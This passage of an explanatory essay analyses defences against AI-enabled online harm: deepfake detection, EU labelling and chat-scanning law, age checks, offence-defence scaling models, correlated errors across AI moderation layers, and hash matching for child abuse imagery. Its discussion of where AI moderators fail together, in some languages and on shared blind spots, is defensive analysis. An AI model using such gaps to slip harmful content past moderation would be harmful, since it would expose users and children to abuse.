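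*Deepfake-Eval-2024*, published by Chandra and colleagues in 2025, tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. It scored them on AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine file. Compared with earlier tests, the AUC of open-source detectors fell by 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images. Commercial detectors and detectors retrained on the new material did better, but were still less accurate than human forensic analysts. The results show that a detector can score well on familiar fakes and much worse on new ones, but they don't measure today's accuracy, because the generators and detectors tested are now old.

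### What labelling law requires

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required companies to tell people about several uses of AI, which Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* lists as interactive AI, synthetic content, deepfakes, and systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data. Developers of generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can detect. Those who publish deepfakes or some kinds of AI-written text on matters of public interest must disclose that the material is artificial.

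The law leaves the choice of method fairly open. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code with practical steps for complying. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal*. The duties themselves were not postponed, although Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the rules for high-risk systems moved to December 2027. Breaking the transparency rules can cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Companies don't have to label what they published before August.

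California passed a narrower law in 2024, which requires large developers to put hidden marks in AI-made images, video and audio and to offer the public a free tool for finding them.

Labeling laws will mostly change what honest companies do. Scammers are already committing fraud, so they have little reason to fear a fine for a missing label. Labels can still help if nearly all the popular tools add them, because some attackers won't bother to find a tool that doesn't.

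Platforms also don't always report that a file is AI-generated, even when they could know. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house, changed its reporting form in October 2023 so that companies could flag files as AI-generated. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, its staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos between January 2023 and December 2025. Companies flagged just over 11,000, or about 7 per cent as many. Some companies may have looked and failed to recognise the files, while others may never have looked, and the totals don't show how many files were missed for each reason.

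### Whether "made by AI" is the right question

Even a perfect detector would tell a platform less than one might expect. The chance that an AI-made post is harmful is

P(harmful | AI) = P(harmful) × P(AI | harmful) / P(AI)

Suppose one post in a thousand is harmful, AI made 60 per cent of the harmful posts, and AI made 30 per cent of all posts. The chance that an AI-made post is harmful is then 0.001 × 0.6 / 0.3, or one in 500. That is twice the rate for all posts, but 499 out of 500 AI-made posts are still harmless. A detector of AI-made posts would also miss the 40 per cent of harmful posts that people made without AI.

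AI use becomes a weaker sign of harm as AI becomes more common. If 90 per cent of all posts and 95 per cent of harmful ones involve AI, a post flagged by a perfect AI detector is only about 6 per cent more likely to be harmful than the average post. By then it will also be hard to say whether a post involves AI, because a phone may have sharpened the photograph and a chatbot may have corrected the caption.

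For some harms, it does matter whether AI made the content. A fake recording of a candidate admitting to a crime is harmful because people think it is real, so proof that AI made it mostly settles whether the use is harmful. In child abuse cases, a real photograph may mean there is a child to rescue, so NCMEC considers AI labels critical for helping the police decide which reports to investigate first.

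A file labeled "AI-generated" may still involve a real child. In 2025, NCMEC received more than 400,000 reports connected with generative AI. More than 145,000 of them concerned people who had used AI to engage with or alter an abuse file. At least 200,000 others didn't include enough information to tell how the person had used AI. The label is only a rough guide for police, who need to know whether a child is in danger.

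Signed metadata may be more useful for showing that something is genuine, much as Jervis's peaceful states identify themselves by what they buy. A newspaper can sign its photographs so that readers recognise them and politicians can't as easily dismiss them as fakes. But many honest people can't or shouldn't sign anything. A protester who films the police, for example, may have to remove the metadata to stay safe. Platforms that treated unsigned footage as suspicious would punish the people who most need anonymity.

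### Signals that are expensive to fake

Platforms can examine accounts as well as content. Kelley and colleagues note that common defences against scams include classifiers for both, along with browser warnings. An account classifier can use the account's age, how many strangers it contacts, how many other accounts share its device and how many people have blocked it.

To compare this with the AI detector, using invented figures, suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a scammer. Suppose also that in a given week, 30 per cent of scam accounts send the same first message to 200 strangers within an hour, but only one ordinary account in 10,000 does. Three-quarters of the accounts that do this would then belong to scammers. The signal misses most scammers, but an account it flags is far more likely to be harmful than a post that a perfect AI detector flags.

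Suspicious behavior is also hard for scammers to avoid. AI lets them sound like ordinary users with almost no effort, but behaving like ordinary users limits what they can do. A scammer who slows down to ten messages a day per account needs 20 accounts to reach 200 people in a day. Payments are even harder to disguise. A bank may see several people who have never paid each other before all send large sums to an account that opened last week. As with Jervis's tanks, the best signals come from things that attackers must do and other people rarely need to do.

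Behaviour doesn't reveal every harmful user. A teenager who sends one fake photograph to a group chat looks like any other teenager, and a scammer who takes over an old account inherits its history of ordinary use. The signals also flag some ordinary people, such as a volunteer who invites 200 neighbours to a meeting or a migrant who sends savings to a relative's new account. In such cases, a warning or a short delay is a better first response than a ban. To notice unusual behaviour, a company also has to keep records of everybody's usual behaviour, which many users would object to if they knew.

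### Scanning private messages

People disagree most fiercely about whether a defence is also surveillance when companies search private messages for child abuse. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as the companies that currently do this voluntarily under EU rules. They rely on a temporary exemption from EU privacy law, and legislators have struggled to agree on that exemption.

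The European Parliament at one point wanted to keep the exemption until August 2027 but limit searches for new abuse images and for grooming to targeted cases, after a specific report. On 26 March 2026 it rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). The exemption expired on 3 April. In July the EU adopted a new one that lasts until April 2028, as Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports.

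Several conditions in the new rules should make the searches easier to tell from general surveillance. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) allows software that scans text to look for patterns that suggest abuse, but the software must not be able to work out what the conversation is about. To find grooming, it may use only relevant indicators and objective risk factors, such as a large age difference and the likely presence of a child. A person must confirm any suspected grooming or previously unknown image before the company reports it. Companies must also tell users about the scanning, let them complain, and publish their numbers and rates of false positives every year.

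Supporters of scanning have a strong case. According to the same law, voluntary searches help identify and rescue victims. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports that Catherine de Bolle, the head of the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern when the old exemption was about to expire. Companies also need to know what is legal. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), by the anoni.net community, reports that the Commission's representative in the negotiations over permanent rules said legal uncertainty was one reason not every company searched at scale.

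Opponents object that the software searches everyone's messages, including those of people nobody suspects. The law itself classes this as an interference with the privacy of all users. According to Reuter, the German Bar Association argues that mass surveillance doesn't become lawful just because companies carry it out voluntarily. It wants each search to require concrete suspicion and a judge's approval, and it wants conversations between lawyers and clients to be protected. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a campaigner's account, reports that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. Victims need privacy too, since they may want to confide in a trusted adult or a lawyer before going to the police.

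What the software looks for largely determines how well outsiders can tell scanning from spying. Matching pictures against a list of known abuse images is the narrowest task. A classifier that searches for new abuse images has to assess every picture, including parents' photographs of their own children at the beach. Detecting grooming requires analysing conversations. The member states disagree about which of these searches to allow. At least nine want permanent rules that allow all three, several others would leave out grooming, and some would permit only searches for known images. The Parliament wants searches limited to known images and specific users, with approval in advance.

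Critics fear that permission to search for known images will be extended to other material. Jervis describes a similar tendency in states that seek buffer zones, which then need protecting too. He quotes Balfour's complaint about the gateways that Britain guarded to protect India: "Those gateways are getting further and further away from India." The risk of expansion is a reason to write the limits into law rather than leave them to each company. Expansion isn't inevitable, though, and the Parliament's vote in March shows that legislators can take a power away.

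End-to-end encryption makes the dispute harder. It scrambles messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them, so the company can't search them on its servers. The company could instead have the user's phone check each message before encrypting it, a method called client-side scanning. But outsiders would find it harder to know what millions of phones were searching for, and an attacker or a government that gained control of the list of search targets could search for something else. The temporary rules exclude any message to which encryption "is, has been or will be applied", which seems to rule out client-side scanning as well.

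Negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages from the permanent rules too. However, Reuter reports that in a document leaked on 1 December 2026, the Irish government, which was chairing the talks, proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning. The next round of talks was due on 8 December. If that round fails, the temporary rules continue until 2028.

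Some of this disagreement is about facts, such as how many children the searches help and how many innocent users they expose. The companies' yearly error figures should help answer these questions, as would a comparison of police investigations before, during and after the gap between April and July 2026. But Jervis observes that leaders who agree about the facts can still disagree about how much to give up for more security, so better figures won't settle how much privacy to sacrifice to rescue children.

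British and American law assign responsibility for finding child abuse material differently. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use approved technology to find it, including in private messages. The government said before the Act passed that Ofcom would do so only where it was technically feasible, which postponed the argument over encryption. American federal law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material they find, but doesn't require them to look for it. If the government ordered the searches, defendants could argue that the companies were acting as its agents and had searched them without a warrant.

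### Age and identity checks

Age checks protect children by requiring adults to prove their age. Since July 2025, services in the UK that allow pornography have had to use "highly effective" checks, which can include an identity document, confirmation from a bank or software that estimates age from a face. In June 2025, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. Supporters point out that shops have long checked the age of people who buy alcohol. Opponents reply that a website, unlike a shopkeeper, may keep a copy of the customer's ID.

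In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that attackers who breached an outside contractor might have obtained ID photographs of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review appeals about age. A leak from a pornography site or a forum for gay teenagers could be much worse, and some adults will avoid lawful material rather than risk one.

Estimating age from a face doesn't require an identity document, but it makes more mistakes than checking one. Suppose the estimates are right on average, with a typical error (standard deviation) of three years. If a site admits everyone who appears to be at least 18, about 37 per cent of 17-year-olds get in. Raising the threshold to 23 cuts that to about 2 per cent, but the software then turns away 84 per cent of 20-year-olds, who have to prove their age some other way. A higher threshold keeps out more minors only by turning away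 more adults, so the tool can't separate the two groups.

A better-designed age check would reveal less. A bank or government office that already knows someone's age can issue a digital token that proves only that the holder is over 18. If the site never learns the person's name and the issuer never learns which site they visited, the check protects children without creating a record of what adults read. Outsiders can also inspect how the system works, so users don't have to rely on the company's promises. But the check doesn't stop an adult from lending a token to a child.

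Identity checks meant to stop scammers can't be very private, because they have to link accounts to a person. They make accounts more expensive for scammers and let a platform ban the person behind several of them. But criminals can buy or borrow other people's identities, and a refugee may have no accepted document. Anonymity also protects people such as a woman hiding from a violent husband or a dissident whose government can demand the platform's records. A platform could require identity checks only for risky activities, such as advertising investments or receiving payments from strangers, and let everyone else read and talk under any name they like.

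## What happens when attack and defence both grow

Generative AI lets scammers send more messages and platforms check more of them, so both sides can multiply their efforts at once. A cost ratio measured today may not hold when they do. Lynn-Jones's balance of 3:1, for example, implies that if $3 million overcomes a $1 million defence, $6 million will overcome a $2 million one. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) explain why this can be wrong. Half a wall along a border is nearly useless because an invader can go around it, so doubling the budget to finish the wall much more than doubles the protection. They think France might have done notably better in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources, since cost was one reason the French hadn't extended their forts along the Belgian border.

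### Gaps and saturation

Garfinkel and Dafoe start from a contest success function, *F*(*A*, *D*), which gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests *A* and the defender invests *D*. Success can mean whatever the attacker wants, such as land captured or money stolen. They define the ratio-for-success as the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment the attacker needs to reach a chosen level of success, so a higher ratio means an easier attack. This is close to Jervis's cost ratio, except that it can change as the defender's budget grows.

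One of their examples is a program with *N* undiscovered flaws. Each side finds flaws at random, one for each unit of effort, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so as long as neither side's effort exceeds *N*, the expected number of usable flaws is

*F*(*A*, *D*) = *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

For a program with ten flaws, the table shows how much effort an attacker needs to expect one usable flaw.

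| Defender's effort | Attacker's effort needed | Ratio-for-success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 10 | No amount is enough | 0 |

At low levels of effort, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort by both mostly gives the attacker more to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this gap exploitation. Once the defender has found more than half the flaws, extra effort by both leaves the attacker fewer to exploit, which they call defensive saturation. They call the whole pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Someone who measured the ratio only at efforts of one, three and five would conclude that more effort on both sides keeps making defence worse, although defence starts to improve soon after that point.

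They find the same pattern in invasions. Suppose a front has ten points, each with room for one unit of force per side, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. If each side has two units, a defender who covers every point equally has only a fifth of a unit at each, so the attacker can break through at two points by putting a full unit at each. If each side has five units, the defender can keep half a unit at every point, and the attacker can't break through anywhere.

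Missile defence is different because each interceptor can stop only one incoming missile, so the defender can't close a gap permanently. If a ship fires one interceptor at every missile and 80 per cent of the interceptors hit, two out of ten missiles get through, or 20 out of a hundred. Doubling both missiles and interceptors doubles the damage, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors to stop every missile. They leave phishing and terrorism for later research.

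Checking posts one at a time is more like missile defence than fixing software. If a platform misses 5 per cent of 100,000 harmful posts, 5,000 get through. If attackers double their posts and the platform doubles its checks, 10,000 get through. To prevent this increase, the platform needs measures that stop many attempts at once, such as closing an account before it has sent most of its messages, or adding a file to a shared hash list.

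### Where platforms leave gaps

The best-documented gap in defences is between languages, and spending more on models doesn't necessarily close it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open moderation systems on hateful statements that contained no slurs or insults, and on harmless ones that resembled hate. It used AUC to measure how well a small and a large version of Qwen3Guard ranked the hateful statements above the harmless ones. The average across nine languages was 0.65 for the small model and 0.81 for the large one. In Arabic, AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi written in Latin letters it stayed at 0.54, barely better than guessing. At its standard setting, the large model missed 9 per cent of the hateful statements in English and 63 per cent in Arabic, where the small model missed 50 per cent. Two of the three authors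 work for a company that sells safety software. The exact figures may also not carry over to social media, because Qwen3Guard's developers built it to screen requests to chatbots.

In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) found something similar using conversations with AI assistants in ten African languages. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 97 per cent in English and 78 per cent when both the conversation and the policy were in an African language. A version six times larger fell from 95 to 52 per cent. The African-language material was machine-translated, so translation errors may account for part of the drop.

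These gaps can close when developers work on them. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) tested 13 recent models with harmful requests in ten languages and found that, for the most advanced models, the safety gap between better-resourced and less-resourced languages had largely disappeared. This is a good sign for moderation, although refusing a request is a different task from moderating a post. Closing other gaps requires people. Community Notes, the system on X in which users write and rate corrections, needs raters with differing views, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that small-language communities may have too few of them.

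Murphy and Stone note that the eventual advantage for defenders depends on companies investing in defence. A small service, such as a forum with two volunteer moderators, may never invest enough to reach the level where saturation begins. According to Integrity Institute's *How Generative AI Makes Content Moderation Both Harder and Easier*, large platforms mostly develop their own detection models, while smaller companies may rely on outside vendors. A vendor gives them better protection than they could build themselves, but an attacker who finds a weakness in the vendor's detection can use it against every customer.

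New formats reopen gaps that a platform had already closed. In the software example, saturation lasts only if defenders find flaws faster than developers introduce them. Similarly, a platform that moderates text well and then adds live voice rooms has to start again with few labelled examples. Private channels are even harder to moderate. When messages are end-to-end encrypted, the company has to rely on user reports and account behaviour, however much it spends on classifiers.

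Even where saturation is possible, it may not be worth the money. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) shows that a defence strong enough to remove the attacker's incentive can cost more than the losses it prevents. For a platform that bears only a small share of its users' losses, such a defence will stop being worthwhile at a lower cost.

### Many attempts against many layers

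*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists two common arguments about hacking that point in opposite directions. Attackers need only one success, but they also have to get past every defence. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2025) combines both in a model of layered defence, meaning several checks in a row that an attack must all pass. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, an attempt gets through with probability *p*ⁿ. The chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds is

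*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ

When the chance of a breach is small, it is roughly *N* × *p*ⁿ. Doubling the number of attempts doubles it, and each extra layer multiplies it by *p*.

Suppose every layer is poor and fails 43 per cent of the time. Ten layers let through only about one attempt in 4,600, so five attempts have about a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a breach. If attackers make five million attempts instead, 27 layers keep the chance below 0.1 per cent. A millionfold increase in attempts therefore requires fewer than three times as many layers.

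The formula applies only if the attempts differ from one another. A computer worm may attack a million machines in the same way, and a defence that stops it once will usually stop it every time. Lohn is concerned that AI agents could each try something new.

Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that a layer they have beaten once stays open to them. Each failed attempt, however, gives the defender a chance to detect and remove the attacker. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers, each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of beating a layer, and the defender has a 5 per cent chance of detecting each attempt. The average attacker would fail 285 times before getting through all 15 layers, and the chance of escaping detection every time is less than one in two million. Lohn concludes that the chance that any of the attackers gets through is below 5 per cent.

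That estimate is too optimistic because it uses the average number of attempts, while most attackers who get in are lucky and need far fewer. With the same figures, an attacker has about a 51 per cent chance of beating a given layer before the defender detects a failed attempt, and about a one in 22,000 chance of beating all 15. On average, four or five of the 100,000 attackers would get in. The defender would need 22 layers to bring the chance of a breach back below 5 per cent. Lohn's broader conclusion still holds, since ten times as many attackers would require only four more layers.

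The model also assumes that attackers don't tell each other what works, which favours defenders. But online criminals sell each other accounts and access to AI models, and they could sell a working method too. Someone who returns under a new name after a ban counts as another attacker, so cheap accounts increase the number of attackers even if the number of people stays the same.

### From one breach to thousands

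A company guarding a secret cares most about the first breach, because one may be enough to expose the secret. A large platform has some successful abuse every day, so the expected number of successes, *N* × *p*ⁿ, is more useful than the chance of at least one. If scammers send five million messages against ten of the layers described above, at least one will almost certainly get through. But the expected number is only about 1,080, and the layers stop 99.98 per cent of the messages.

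Imperfect defences look much better by this measure, but with the same ten layers, ten times as many messages still produce ten times as many successes. To keep the number of successes steady, the platform needs about three more layers, and it has to apply them to ordinary users' messages as well as scammers'.

### Layers that fail together

The assumption that helps defenders most is that layers fail independently, and platforms are more likely to violate it than any other. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which every layer has holes and an accident happens only where the holes line up. If a platform builds all its layers from similar AI models, many of the holes will line up.

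Suppose that a share *q* of attempts defeats every layer at once, perhaps because they use a slang that none of the models understands. The layers fail independently on the rest. The expected number of successes is then

*N* × [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*ⁿ]

This can't fall below *q* × *N*, however many layers the platform adds. The table shows the result for five million attempts against layers that otherwise fail 43 per cent of the time.

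| Layers | No shared failures | *q* = 0.1% | *q* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73,500 | 78,400 | 122,800 |
| 10 | 1,080 | 6,080 | 51,100 |
| 27 | Fewer than 1 | 5,000 | 50,000 |

With a shared failure rate, *q*, of 1 per cent, going from ten layers to 27 prevents almost no successful attacks. Keeping ten layers and reducing *q* to 0.1 per cent would prevent about 45,000.

Nobody seems to have measured *q* for a platform's whole chain of defences, but shared failures are common elsewhere. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written by separate people failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Other researchers repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and found the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), all 15 models tested were wrong on 1.6 per cent of the questions.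 If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong together on only 0.003 per cent of the questions, even if each model had been wrong half the time.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of the applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 per cent if the employers had chosen applicants independently at random. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, and some employers drew the same model, so not all of the overlap in rejections came from shared errors. But when Kim and colleagues looked only at mistakes, they found that more accurate models made more similar ones, even when the models came from different companies.

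Buying models from several companies may therefore help less than one would hope. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. Three leading models from different companies were each right more than 90 per cent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. A leading model's errors overlapped much less with those of small open-weight models, so adding a weaker model may give more protection than adding another strong one.

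Combining different kinds of evidence is a more promising remedy. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, recommends protections that rely on different measurements and technologies. A platform could combine a model that reads messages with a limit on how many strangers a new account can contact. A scammer who finds a phrase that fools the model would still face the limit. Adding a second model that reads the same messages would protect the platform less than the limit does, because the same phrase could fool both models.

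### The cost to innocent users

Lohn acknowledges that extra layers can slow people down and annoy them. On a platform, extra layers also block harmless posts. If each layer wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless posts, independently of the others, ten layers block almost 10 per cent of them and 27 layers block 24 per cent. These totals would be lower if several layers wrongly blocked the same posts, but the mistakes would then fall repeatedly on the same users.

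*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured both kinds of error for several small open-weight models on the same items. The table combines the results for two of these models, on the assumption that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Harmful items missed | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 alone | 7.5% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 alone | 26% | 15% |
| Block if either model flags the item | 2% | 38% |
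| Block only if both models flag it | 32% | 4% |

The models are old and the test included deliberately difficult items, so a platform could expect lower error rates, but the trade-off would remain. Lohn's layers follow the "either" rule, in which any layer can stop an attempt. TikTok's two-stage system follows the "both" rule, which saves money but misses whatever either check misses. A platform can soften the "either" rule by using warnings, delays or human review instead of blocking everything a single layer flags.

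### Attackers who adapt or move

Lohn's formula keeps *p* fixed as the number of attackers grows, but attackers work hardest to defeat the defences that stop them most often. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models an arms race in which attackers use AI both to strengthen their attacks and to make the defender's tools less effective. The more a defender has invested in detection, the more an attacker can gain from learning to evade it. Under Bono's assumptions, the race still reaches an equilibrium, though sometimes one in which both sides spend heavily.

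The number of places a defender has to protect also matters. A platform may have to watch sign-ups, comments, private messages and payments with one team of fixed size. In Bono's model, if warnings from one place don't help in any other, spreading the team over ten places instead of one makes an extra unit of attack ten times as effective relative to an extra unit of defence. If every warning is equally useful everywhere, the number of places makes no difference. Even if a warning is only a tenth as useful elsewhere, sharing it cuts the attacker's advantage by about half.

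Sharing between companies could help in the same way, and it would also make it harder for scammers to escape a good filter by switching services. Bono argues that companies overspend on private defences, which partly redirect attackers to somebody else, and underspend on shared warnings, which help everyone. Bono didn't derive this argument formally, and the overspending seems less likely on platforms, where users bear most of the losses, but the advice about sharing still holds. Some attackers can also switch services more easily than others. A scammer looking for lonely people can move to another dating app, but a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate has to use a service that their classmates use.

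### Assumptions that favour attackers

Some assumptions in Lohn's model make defenders look weaker than they are. Lohn treats every attempt as independent, but the similarities between AI models, which weaken a chain of defences, probably also make attacks resemble one another. If a thousand scammers use the same AI model to write their messages, a filter that recognises one message may catch hundreds of others.

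Giving every layer the same failure rate is also a cautious assumption. Two layers that each fail half the time let through a quarter of all attempts. If one layer never fails and the other always does, the average failure rate is the same but nothing gets through, so one excellent layer can stop more attacks than several mediocre ones. Lohn also ignores the chance that a repair made after one attack will stop other attackers, as when a platform closes a loophole in its sign-up process.

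The number of layers of defence depends on the harm. A romance scammer may have to get past an account check, a spam filter, the victim's doubts and a bank. These rely on different evidence, so they are less likely to fail together. A fake nude photograph sent to a class group chat may face one automated check, or none, before the other students see it.

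## Child sexual abuse imagery

Platforms have relied mainly on hash matching, an automated check against lists of known images, to find images of child sexual abuse. It suited the problem unusually well for years because the same images kept reappearing and innocent users had no reason to post them. By 2023 such images were illegal in all but ten countries, according to a count that Kelley and colleagues cite. Both of Jervis's conditions therefore favoured defenders, since checking took little effort and harmful files were easy to tell from harmless ones. Generative AI weakens the first advantage because newly made images aren't on the lists.

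### How software recognises a known picture

To catch altered copies, platforms use perceptual hashes, which describe roughly what a picture looks like. The best known is Microsoft's PhotoDNA, but a simpler method shows the principle. A program shrinks the picture to a grey grid, nine squares wide and eight high. In each row, it compares every square with the one to its right and writes 1 if the left square is brighter and 0 if it isn't. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give a fingerprint of 64 digits. Saving the picture at a smaller size or lower quality changes only a few digits, because the bright parts stay bright. The program treats two pictures as copies if their fingerprints differ in few enough digits.

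The threshold matters a great deal when the list is long. If the digits of unrelated pictures agreed only by chance, two of them would differ in ten places or fewer about once in 100 million comparisons. At that rate, a platform that allowed ten differences and compared each upload with 12 million fingerprints would wrongly match about one innocent picture in nine. Allowing only four differences would cut this to about one in two million, but the platform would miss more altered copies. A longer fingerprint is a better solution. Meta's PDQ uses 256 digits, which makes chance matches extremely rare even with 31 differences allowed. Real pictures aren't random, though, so two photographs with a similar layout can still match by mistake.

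The fingerprint records a picture's pattern of light and dark rather than the identity of the person shown. A newly generated picture has its own pattern, so it matches nothing on the list, even if it shows the face of a child whose real abuse images have been listed for years.

### Why old files are cheap to catch and new ones are not

NCMEC, the American clearing house, received 21.3 million reports in 2025, nearly all from companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The attached files included 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos. By the end of the year, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million fingerprints with 78 companies that chose to use them.

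NCMEC's analysts examine each file at least three times before adding it to the list, but they don't have to repeat this work when the file turns up again. If one examination costs *r* and the file later turns up *k* times, the cost per appearance is 3*r*/*k*. At 65 cents an examination, the price of the commercial video reviews described earlier, a file that turns up 1,000 times costs about a fifth of a cent per appearance, and a file that turns up once costs $1.95. Trained analysts probably cost more, but the first file would still cost a thousandth as much per appearance as the second. Some files turn up very often. Images of one child have circulated for 20 years and have reached NCMEC more than 1.4 million times.

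In 2025, 48 per cent of the reported images and 28 per cent of the videos were unique, so the average image was reported about twice during the year and the average video between three and four times. Unique images can include ones that hash matching already recognises, so the 48 per cent is not the share it would miss. A photograph from 2005 that was reported 500 times in 2025 counts as one unique image, and it may have been on the hash list for years.

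In 2023, NCMEC received a million reports in a day for the first time, because of a single viral meme. Kelley and colleagues note that it coped only because software could group the copies together. If *k* had fallen so far that these were a million different pictures, adding them all to the list would have taken three million examinations. At half a minute each, that is 25,000 hours, or a year's work for about 14 people. An abuser with an image generator can make new pictures for almost nothing, so for files nobody has seen before, Jervis's cost ratio is heavily against the defender.

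Two things make this less serious. First, AI-made pictures also recirculate, and once somebody has found and listed one, later copies are as easy to detect as those of any other listed file. Second, defenders are often looking for a person, who may have many files. Suppose someone has 500 pictures and each has a 1 per cent chance of being on the list. A scan that recognises every listed file has a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the chance per picture falls to 0.1 per cent, the scan has only about a 39 per cent chance of finding any.

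British border officers already use such a scan. It takes about 15 seconds to check a phone against a police database of known images, according to the British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In trials, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent, and 70 per cent yielded useful intelligence. But the factsheet says the scan can't detect new material if the device holds nothing from the database.

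### What the 1.5 million AI reports contain

NCMEC's most widely quoted figure on AI is that 1.5 million of the reports it received in 2025 had some connection with the technology. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives the breakdown below. Most of the figures are minimums, so they don't add up exactly to the total.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's AI division, with no information that police could act on | 1.1 million |
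| CSAM in other training data | 12,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI-made CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users trying to make it from an uploaded picture | 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file with AI, with no written prompt in the report | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chats | 3,000 |
| Some use of AI, but too little information to say what | 133,000 |

More than 1.1 million of the 1.5 million AI-related reports to NCMEC came from Amazon, which had found possible abuse images in data collected for training AI models. The total therefore does not measure how many people made abuse images with AI. Amazon's reports named no offender or victim, and the pictures could be photographs of abuse that had been online for years rather than AI-generated images. Finding them in training data is a sign that a defence is working.

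About 182,000 reports, or 12 per cent of the total, concerned people who possessed AI-made CSAM, made it or tried to. Of these, 145,000 were about people who, in NCMEC's words, used AI "to engage or alter" an existing abuse file, and some of them may not have produced a new image. Only about 7,000 reports clearly concerned people who had made or possessed AI-generated material.

The growth rate is also easy to misread. NCMEC counted 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024, so the total rose 22-fold in a year, or about sixfold without Amazon's reports. Nobody outside NCMEC can say how much the number of offenders rose, because NCMEC hasn't broken down the 2024 figure as it did the 2025 one. The figures on its own pages for 2025 don't quite match. The total of more than 400,000 mentioned earlier comes from another version, which leaves out Amazon's reports and lists over 200,000 unexplained reports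 instead of 133,000.

The inflated headline is not a reason to dismiss the problem. By the end of 2025, NCMEC's staff had labelled 158,000 files as AI-made, far more than the 11,000 or so that companies flagged. But the staff labelled 14.6 million files of all kinds in 2025 alone, so even if all 158,000 had arrived that year, they would have been about 1 per cent of the files labelled.

### The Internet Watch Foundation's figures

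The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that searches for abuse images and has them removed, found a similar share. It recorded 449,298 abuse images in 2025 and identified 4,586 of them, or 1 per cent, as AI-made, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Of the AI-made images, 23 per cent fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

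The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found far more AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 than in 2024, but fewer AI-made images. It found 3,443 videos in 2025 and 13 the year before, a more than 260-fold increase, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that images and videos together rose by 14 per cent. Given that rise, the charity's two-year total of 15,036 images and videos implies that it found about 7,000 AI-made images in 2024 and about a third fewer in 2025.

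The IWF's analysts think some offenders switched to video when new open-source video models came out. The charity also warns that its totals are a poor measure of how much material exists, because they depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The number of images rose again in the first half of 2026, to 6,310, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*).

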